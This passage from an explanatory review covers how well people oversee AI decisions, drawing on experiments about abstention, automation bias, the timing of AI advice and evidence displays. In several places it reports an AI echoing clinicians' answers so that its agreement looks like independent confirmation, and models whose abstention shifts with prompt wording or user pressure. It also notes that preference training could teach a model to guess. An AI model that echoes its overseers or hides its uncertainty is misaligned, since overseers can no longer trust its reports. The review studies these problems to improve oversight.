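which means that q must be above about 63%. The AI was right on 57.7% of the pictures it would really hand over, so the prediction would still do harm, but it would cost about 0.7 points instead of the 1.8 in the experiment.

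The break-even point was higher in a second experiment. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether a shopper's phrase described a laptop or a jacket. A fictional system suggested the right label for 20 clear phrases. For ten ambiguous ones, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", one group saw the right label, another saw the wrong label and a third saw none.

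People were right on 76% of the ambiguous phrases when they saw right suggestions, 42% when they saw wrong ones and 69% when they saw none. Showing suggestions would therefore raise accuracy only if more than about 79% of them were right. That figure is rough, because the gap between 76% and 69% could be due to chance. Many participants didn't notice the influence. In the group with wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggested labels had not affected their decisions.

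In both experiments, an AI accurate enough for its guess to help people would have been more accurate on its own than those people were after seeing its guess. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would let such an AI answer alone. Showing people the guess is more useful when a person has to make the decision anyway, or knows something the AI doesn't.

Participants in both experiments saw a verdict with no indication of how weak the evidence for it was. A calibrated probability close to 50% would have shown them that the verdict was little better than a guess.

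### Choosing what to automate, disclose or hand over

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested probabilities of this kind in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In their setup, each case is either left to the AI, given to a person with the AI's probability, or given to a person without it.

The method requires one curve, V(x), which is the share of decisions people get right when a calibrated AI tells them that a statement has probability x of being true. An AI that decides alone picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone wherever that probability is higher than V(x).

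To estimate the curve, the researchers asked 1,501 people in 2024 to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web. The table gives three points on the curve.

| AI's stated chance that the statement is true | AI alone right | People who see that figure right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
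| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The two performed equally well when the AI gave a statement about a 33% or 69% chance of being true, so the best policy is to have people judge the statements between those figures and automate the rest. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% chance.

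The curve can predict how well an untested design will work, as long as people respond only to the stated probability and not to how the designer selected the cases. The researchers checked this with five designs and about 2,000 new participants. Predictions based on the first group's data were all within 1.6 points of the results.

| Who decides the confident cases | What people see | Final accuracy | Human time per statement |
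|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI | Only the average for handed-over statements | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | One of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | Only the average for all statements | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to judge. GPT-4o alone would have been right on 73.3%, so handing the doubtful statements to people improved on full automation by 1.6 points. Also showing people GPT-4o's probability on those statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Bondi and colleagues found clear harm from showing the prediction. The difference in format may partly explain the different results, although the tasks also differed.

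When people decided every statement, they did worse than the AI alone, even when they could see its probability. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to overconfidence. They estimate that correcting people's excessive trust in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by 0.1. Where the law or an organisation's policy requires a person to decide every case, the display with three levels seems to work as well as the exact probability.

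Automation also reduces human oversight, which these accuracy figures don't measure. The best design automates more than half of the statements, and nobody can override those decisions before they take effect. An organisation that adopts it can check most of its individual decisions only afterwards.

The case for handing statements over to people also weakens as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, was right on 86.4% of a sample of these statements when it could search the web. The researchers combined its probabilities with the curve from 2024. The best design would then hand over 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and reach 86.7% accuracy, a gain of only 0.3 points. Having people decide everything with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These are projections, and people might respond differently to a stronger model. The answer key also limits them,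 because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers examined.

### Letting users decide when the AI may answer

Users can also decide when an AI may act without them. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied this in two trivia tournaments (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026), where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. A moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and any person or AI could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned the team ten points and access to a bonus question. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and bar it from answering that question again. Between questions, a team could mute an AI to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

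The researchers estimate that muting increased the scores of eight of the nine teams. Together, the teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect knowledge of the questions and of how the AIs would behave. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points, and 18% came an average of about ten questions too early. These figures are estimates because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had not answered.

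One AI was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI for the rest of the game. A confidence threshold of 90% would have let this answer through. But muting the AI also meant losing any right answers it might have given on later questions. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that let people switch an AI off by topic or difficulty. Teams already muted the AIs more often in subjects where they were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning.

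On the bonus questions, people made a first guess, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then gave the team's final answer. The teams achieved complementary performance, with final answers right 81.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% for first guesses. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored 77.5%. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs have different weaknesses, so the two may complement each other less in ordinary work. When teams relied on the AIs' stated confidence to choose an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. They rarely did this, so the figure is uncertain, but confidence scores this uninformative would also be a poor basis for setting a threshold for withholding answers.

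### Language models that decline to answer

A simple classifier with a fixed threshold abstains whenever its score is too low. A language model may instead abstain by writing that it can't answer, and the wording of the question can strongly affect how often it does.

Models also differ greatly in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. When a wrong answer replaced the right one, every model abstained more often, but the increase was statistically clear for only two. Abstention by the other six was therefore weak evidence that the right answer was missing.

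*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that three models abstained on 34.5% of true-or-false questions once "Unknown" was an option. Their accuracy fell by 19.8 points because they abstained on many questions they had previously answered correctly. Replacing "Unknown" with unrelated words had a similar effect, which suggests that much of this abstention was not due to uncertainty.

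The earlier conversation also affects how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41.3 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss when the evidence was neutral. A confident earlier statement in the assistant's own voice lowered abstention by 31.9 points in Google's Gemma. An organisation that relies on a language model to abstain should therefore measure coverage and errors with the instructions and conversations its staff use, and repeat the measurements whenever the model changes.

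Commercial pressure may also work against abstention. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI's responses to 18 general questions. Participants recognised that false answers were less accurate than true ones, yet they were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. They rated unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Giving a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when the AI refused two questions but made no clear difference when it refused four. The researchers warn that training a model on users' preferences could therefore teach it to guess.

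### Errors and costs that remain

Abstention does not catch confident errors. In the example with 1,000 cases, the AI alone makes 112 errors, and 32 of them are among the 800 cases it keeps. Auditing 40 of those 800 cases at random would find fewer than two of the 32 errors on average. Regular audits can still show whether the error rate is rising, for example because the system has started to receive a new kind of case.

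If people do review the answered cases, they may take the lack of an abstention as a sign that the answer is right. They can reasonably relax somewhat, because the answered cases are safer. With the figures from the earlier checking example, abstention lowers the value of a check from 6.7 to 2.4 per case, which is less than the check's cost of 3. But an overseer who stops checking for that reason will miss all 32 errors.

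There is less evidence that abstention makes the remaining answers look better than they are. Nahar and colleagues found that people did not rate answers as more accurate when the AI sometimes refused than when it never did. Papenmeier and colleagues found no difference in how competent or trustworthy people considered systems that did and did not abstain. But both studies measured opinions, not whether people accepted more wrong answers. Nahar and colleagues also spread refusals evenly across questions regardless of difficulty, so participants had no reason to trust the remaining answers more.

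Designers can also overestimate how well people will do on the cases they receive. In the example, people working alone might be right on 88% of all 1,000 cases. A designer who assumed the same rate for the 200 doubtful ones would expect 944 right answers in total instead of 912. Hard cases also take longer. Bondi and colleagues allowed five to ten seconds for a difficult picture and one second for an easy one, so an AI that handles 80% of the cases may save much less than 80% of the work.

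Some overseers can make a hard case easier by getting more information. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that a medical system could recommend further tests when a patient's data are inconclusive, instead of offering an uncertain diagnosis. It is unclear from these experiments how well this would work. Apart from the trivia players and two wildlife experts, the participants were members of the public recruited online, whose behaviour is a weak guide to what clinicians would do when a system abstains.

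People may also lose skill if they no longer see routine cases, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. In the example, people would decide only a fifth of the cases they used to, and new staff would have few chances to learn what an ordinary case looks like. If people's accuracy on the doubtful cases fell from 72% to below 60%, handing those cases to them would do more harm than good, and an organisation that tracked only the AI's errors would not notice the decline.

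One precaution is to send people a random 5% of the cases the AI would normally keep, without its answer. In the example, this adds 40 cases to the 200 they already handle. It gives them some routine practice, serves as an audit of the AI, and shows whether people are still accurate enough for the threshold to make sense.

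## How much timing, skill and training matter beside format

Handing doubtful cases to people works only if they are good enough at the task, and the same may be true of every other format. If the number of errors overseers catch depends mainly on their skill, their training or when they see the AI's answer, designers who compare displays may be working on the wrong problem.

### What the meta-analyses compare

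The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all from experiments with generative AI, such as language models. The two analyses have almost no studies in common. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

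Both analyses use Hedges' g, which puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups × correction

The correction matters only in small samples. With 20 people in each group, it reduces g by about 2%. If people working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI help average 75.3, g is 0.53.

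| Comparison | g, 2024 analysis | g, 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So AI help improved people's performance, but on average an organisation would have done better using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The −0.35 comes from only 171 results because most of the newer experiments did not test the AI by itself.

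The two analyses seem to disagree about format. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give them less attention. In the 2026 analysis, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained its answer (p = 0.002). The type of AI may account for some of the disagreement. Readers can learn something about the case from a language model's explanation, while older systems often only highlighted parts of the input.

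Neither finding is strong evidence about format, because the analyses compare different experiments. For example, AI help might raise scores by 0.7 standard deviations where the AI is stronger than people and by 0.2 where it is weaker, with or without an explanation. If the AI were stronger in 80% of the experiments with explanations and in 40% of those without, the average gains would be 0.6 and 0.4. Explanations would then appear to help even though they had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory for this kind of reason, and say that controlled experiments are needed to establish causes.

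The 2024 result is an average near zero, which can hide explanations that help in one task and mislead in another. Cohen and colleagues, for example, found opposite results for logic questions and visual puzzles. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations depended on other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

Both analyses also measure performance across all cases, not how many errors people catch. By that measure, the richest display in Mishra and colleagues' car experiment would be an improvement, although participants who saw it overrode fewer of the AI's errors. The larger gains with explanations in 2026 could likewise come from people following a stronger AI more often.

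### Skill relative to the AI

The 2024 analysis found a much larger difference when it divided the experiments by who was better at the task. The human-AI combination beat both people and the AI alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This also compares different experiments, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed only the task and kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

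| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the bird photographs, participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs. With the hotel reviews, participants using the same display were less accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But the tasks also differ in other ways, including that a photograph usually shows the features that distinguish one bird from another, while a well-written fake review may contain no sign that it is fake.

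Working with an AI can also change people's skill. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. Half the students saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without it.

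In a later experiment, people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. An overseer who learns a job alongside an AI may therefore learn its errors too, which gives some reason to share De-Arteaga and colleagues' concern about hotline workers trained with the risk score. The participants were new to an artificial task, so the effect may be weaker in people who already know their job.

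### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A designer can change when overseers see an output without changing the output. If overseers have to give their own answer first, they can't save effort by accepting the AI's, and its answer can't influence their first assessment of the case.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea along with two others. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was right about the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Two of the designs showed its suggestion immediately. Three "cognitive forcing" designs tried to make people think first by requiring an initial answer, imposing a 30-second wait, or showing the suggestion only on request. The analysis covered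 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs.

The table shows which ingredient people removed when the AI was wrong.

| Ingredient removed | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| The one the AI suggested | 64% | 48% | – |
| Another wrong one | 27% | 26% | – |

The forcing designs raised the share of errors people caught from 36% to 52% and more than tripled the share they recovered from. But people who never saw the AI did far better on the same meals. People who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion presumably started out about as accurate as those without AI, so many of them must have given up a right answer after seeing the wrong suggestion.

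Accuracy over all the meals was 56% when the suggestion appeared immediately and 57% with the forcing designs. These averages imply that people with the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%). By a rough calculation, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the override threshold fell. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people more willing to override and a little better at spotting errors.

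The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the main results combine them, so those results don't show how much judging first contributed. The forcing designs were also less popular, and people tended to do better when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted less.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers that gave both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among everyone else. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by about 20 points.

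A more direct test of timing gave the opposite result. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the students. Some participants saw its prediction immediately, and others saw it only after making their own. Half of each group also saw an explanation.

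Answering before seeing the AI's prediction significantly increased over-reliance. The published coefficient implies that it raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by almost 60% (p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. Among participants who answered first, 67% of initial answers were right. Final accuracy across all groups was 73%, the same as the AI's.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case became more open to the AI's view. Another possible explanation is that people who commit to a wrong answer are less likely to reconsider it if the AI then makes the same mistake, and their final decision counts as over-reliance even though they reached it on their own. Participants changed their answer in about 35% of disagreements, but this figure combines right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show which explanation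 is correct.

Other experiments give more support to judging first. Green and Chen's participants made slightly better predictions when they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they judged first, though that alone doesn't show they caught more errors.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

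Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer might be most valuable when an AI that used to work well starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

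The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen image of the sound came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, and those who saw its answer first scored 65%. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the shares of AI errors that people caught.

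This result does not support judging first, but it is weaker evidence that judging first does harm. The researchers had predicted the opposite result. The difference between the groups varied significantly across the four blocks (p = 0.037), but a simple comparison of the groups in the last block alone gives p ≈ 0.09.

Among people who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed. They could still do the task, but they abandoned right answers. Their behaviour makes sense if they believed what the researchers had told them. Someone who is right on 80% of recordings alone, and believes that the AI is right on 96%, would expect to disagree with it on 22.4% of recordings if the two make their mistakes independently. This person should expect the AI to be right in 86% of those disagreements. Once the AI's true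 accuracy falls to 50%, the person is right in 80% of the disagreements.

Overseers who judge first can see that they disagree with the AI, but not which of them is wrong. In this trial, they could work that out only by noticing that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed it. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some blamed themselves for the disagreements.

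Professional experience made no difference to the results, but nearly half of the participants had none. Participants had only a recording and a few facts about each patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient or order another test. Real malfunctions may also be more gradual than this one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor systems for such failures, since they can follow results across many patients.

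### When the AI sees the person's answer

A person's first answer can also influence the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US clinicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others answered first and pasted their answer into the system. In both groups, the AI then wrote a summary comparing the two analyses and criticising each diagnosis.

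Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could easily be chance. They had scored 75% with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The scores measure overall diagnostic quality, so we can't tell from them which order helped clinicians catch more of the AI's errors.

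The AI appeared to copy the clinicians. In a sample of cases where clinicians had answered first, the AI's list included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48%. When the AI had answered first, this happened in only 3% of cases. A second opinion that repeats the first does little to catch errors, and a clinician may take the agreement as independent confirmation. A designer can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, even if the clinician sees the analysis only after answering.

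### Training people to question the AI

Article 14 requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias, which suggests that training should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o if they chose. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

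About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose AI suggestions contained errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others (a 14-point difference after statistical adjustment). They also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%).

If the inserted errors affected only the three altered cases, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in 54% to 62% of those cases, depending on whether the estimate uses the adjusted or the raw difference. When they did, they had either recovered from the error or never seen it because they hadn't consulted the AI.

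The trial's title attributes the harm to automation bias, but one objection is that the trial shows only the effect of bad information. A physician who receives a wrong laboratory result will also make worse diagnoses, and nobody would call that a bias towards laboratories. The trial compared good AI advice with partly wrong AI advice. It had no group that worked without AI, and none that received the same errors from a colleague or textbook.

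Part of the 14-point gap may therefore be the benefit of good advice. The US clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 75% without AI, close to the 73.3% scored by the physicians who received flawed advice. This comparison can't settle the question because it involves different physicians and possibly different cases, but it shows why it's important to include a group without AI.

The physicians' access to other resources and the warning in their training to evaluate the AI's output both support calling it automation bias. To confirm that, researchers would need evidence that physicians with AI advice skipped checks they would otherwise have made.

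A wrong diagnosis harms patients whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on why physicians missed the error. If they skipped checks, an organisation can try to get them to check more. If they checked sensibly and the error was too plausible to notice, they need better evidence or a more reliable AI.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Skitka's flight-simulator experiment did compare types of training, with mixed results. Some raters do benefit from practice at checking AI outputs, which is different from taking a course about AI.

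### Labelling advice as AI or human

To separate automation bias from the effect of bad information, researchers can give people the same wrong advice and vary only who they think it came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one.

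| Fair mark | Average distance from it, colleague's label | Average distance from it, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (proposed mark too harsh) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 (proposed mark too lenient) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the correction was 0.30 points (22%) smaller (p = 0.003). When the mark was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference.

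The 22% figure can make the effect sound larger than it is. The proposed mark was three points too low, and teachers removed about 54% of that error when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 47% when it was labelled as an AI's. Most of the remaining error occurred under both labels. Some teachers may have stayed close to the proposed mark because it was already on the page, and others may have disagreed that all five answers deserved equal weight. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that graded without a proposed mark.

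Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label affected teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but had no clear effect on the others. They advise caution about these differences because the estimates for some of the groups overlap. If the pattern is real, choosing overseers for their familiarity with technology could backfire.

In the experiment with physicians that Sánchez describes, the source label made little difference. Together, the two results suggest that much of the deference in these experiments is to advice in general, with a smaller effect specific to AI in some situations. This makes the bad-information reading of the physicians' trial more plausible, but people can also accept a colleague's advice without checking it.

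### What is left for format to explain

The meal experiment roughly separates the effects of format and timing from those of skill. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw its suggestion chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw it immediately. The 41-point gap represents right answers that people could have reached on their own but didn't after seeing the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs regained 19 of those points, and better displays might regain more. The other 51% of cases were too hard for these people even without misleading advice, so they needed more skill or more evidence.

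An organisation can estimate the same quantities by asking some of its overseers to judge, without AI, cases that the AI got wrong. If they judge half of those cases correctly without the AI but only a fifth with it, changing the display or its timing could make a large difference. If they judge a fifth correctly either way, rearranging the same information is unlikely to help.

A display that adds information can raise accuracy above the unaided level. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested one on 72 physicians with AI training. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each suggestion, shown as a percentage and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of scores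 from three language models from different families.

Physicians with the extra display scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so training alone can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that what appears on the screen still matters to trained overseers, but it isn't evidence for traffic lights in particular. The three models added a check on every suggestion, and physicians might have done just as well with a sentence reporting the result.

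## Helping people check a more accurate AI

Most of the remedies so far work best when the overseer would often be right where the AI is wrong. Such cases become rarer as AI systems improve. An overseer who is right less often than the AI and overrides it whenever the two disagree will introduce more errors than they correct.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave crowd workers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the crowd workers' majority answer on 49.9%. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so the model was right and the majority wrong on about 27.9%. Replacing the model's answers with the majority's would therefore correct 89 errors in every 1,000 questions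 and add about 279.

To improve on such a system, an overseer has to override it mostly in those 89 cases, which requires knowing or finding something the AI missed. For example, Angelova and colleagues suggest that the 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm when they overrode it relied more on relevant information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to highly salient events. According to *Man and Machine*, the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. These explanations are tentative because there were only 62 judges.

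Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model the benefit of showing people an AI's output as the value of the information it adds to what they know, minus the loss from combining the two badly. Their model assumes that people count shared evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did. If the person and the AI know mostly different things, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With a great deal of overlap, showing the output is never worthwhile, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three situations, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

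That leaves a designer two ways to keep oversight useful. The designer can give people only the cases where they still do better than the AI, or change what people see so they use it better. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried both.

### Dividing fact-checks between people and an AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The answer key for each sentence was the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking.

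The AI fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained how they bore on each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with badly formatted output. They used the majority verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. This confidence matched its actual accuracy fairly well.

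The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 crowd workers, who could search online but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually. A majority vote for each sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6% according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix, both lower than the AI's.

But the AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It got 60.5% of those right, while the crowd workers' majority vote got 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest added about 30 right answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

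The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 in the 280 doubtful sentences and 125 in the other 1,638. The AI's confident errors in that second group remained, so overall accuracy could not have risen above 93.5% even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

Next, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They compared ten displays, each with a separate group of about 72 crowd workers. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output with a warning that it could be misleading. "Evidence" means the quotations the AI selected, with links to their sources. Software had confirmed that each quotation matched the text the search returned.

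The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's other results.

| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
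| Evidence and reasoning | Higher | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower (about 53%) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower (about 45%) |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

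Raters who saw a verdict with reasoning, or with a confidence figure, tended to follow it when it was wrong. Those who saw the confidence figure did so even though it was never above 62% on these sentences.

Evidence-only assistance, which shows what the AI found without its reasoning, verdict or confidence, was the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The earlier signal-detection formula can be applied here if any answer that differs from the AI's verdict counts as an override, even when the rater never saw the verdict. Evidence alone raised sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, from about 0.85 without help to about 1.2, and raised the threshold for disagreeing from about 0.1 to 0.2. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, sensitivity was only about 0.95 and the threshold was about 0.6,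 so the reasoning and verdict mostly made people agree with the AI more.

One likely reason is that quotations save people some of the searching but leave them to reach a verdict. In terms of the earlier checking inequality, checking takes less effort, and the AI gives no answer that people could accept without checking.

The case against showing the verdict with reasoning is stronger than the case for showing only evidence. Showing only evidence raised overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), but this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, so chance could have produced it. It also did not significantly outperform six of the other eight kinds of help. The harm from a wrong verdict with reasoning is much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The table doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe either, because raters who saw only a verdict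 were also less accurate when it was wrong, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### When the raters had more practice

The groups in that experiment were too small for majority votes, so the researchers repeated the evidence-only test with 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. This raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%, an example of complementary performance.

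However, the researchers compared this total with the 89.3% from the first wave. They had opened the new test to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A final wave allows a fairer comparison because it tested practised raters with and without help at the same time.

| Who decided the doubtful sentences | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
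| Repeat test, evidence only | 91.3% |
| Final wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Final wave, evidence only | 90.5% |
| Final wave, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Final wave, full display with confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters were 0.2 percentage points more accurate with the evidence than without it, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918 that could easily be chance. Individuals without help were now right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier experiment. This was about as accurate as less practised raters had been with evidence, perhaps because the practised raters had learned to find for themselves what the AI would have shown them. The full display lowered their accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

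So practice could account for about half of the two-point gain in the repeat test, and perhaps more. The exact share can't be determined because the number of votes per sentence also differed between waves.

Paying for accuracy had a similar effect to practice. In separate groups, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. On the doubtful sentences, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, which was no longer a significant difference. Raters offered the bonus still followed wrong verdicts that came with reasoning, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze solvers accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher. A mistake in a plausible written argument is harder to find than a path that crosses a maze wall, even for someone motivated to look.
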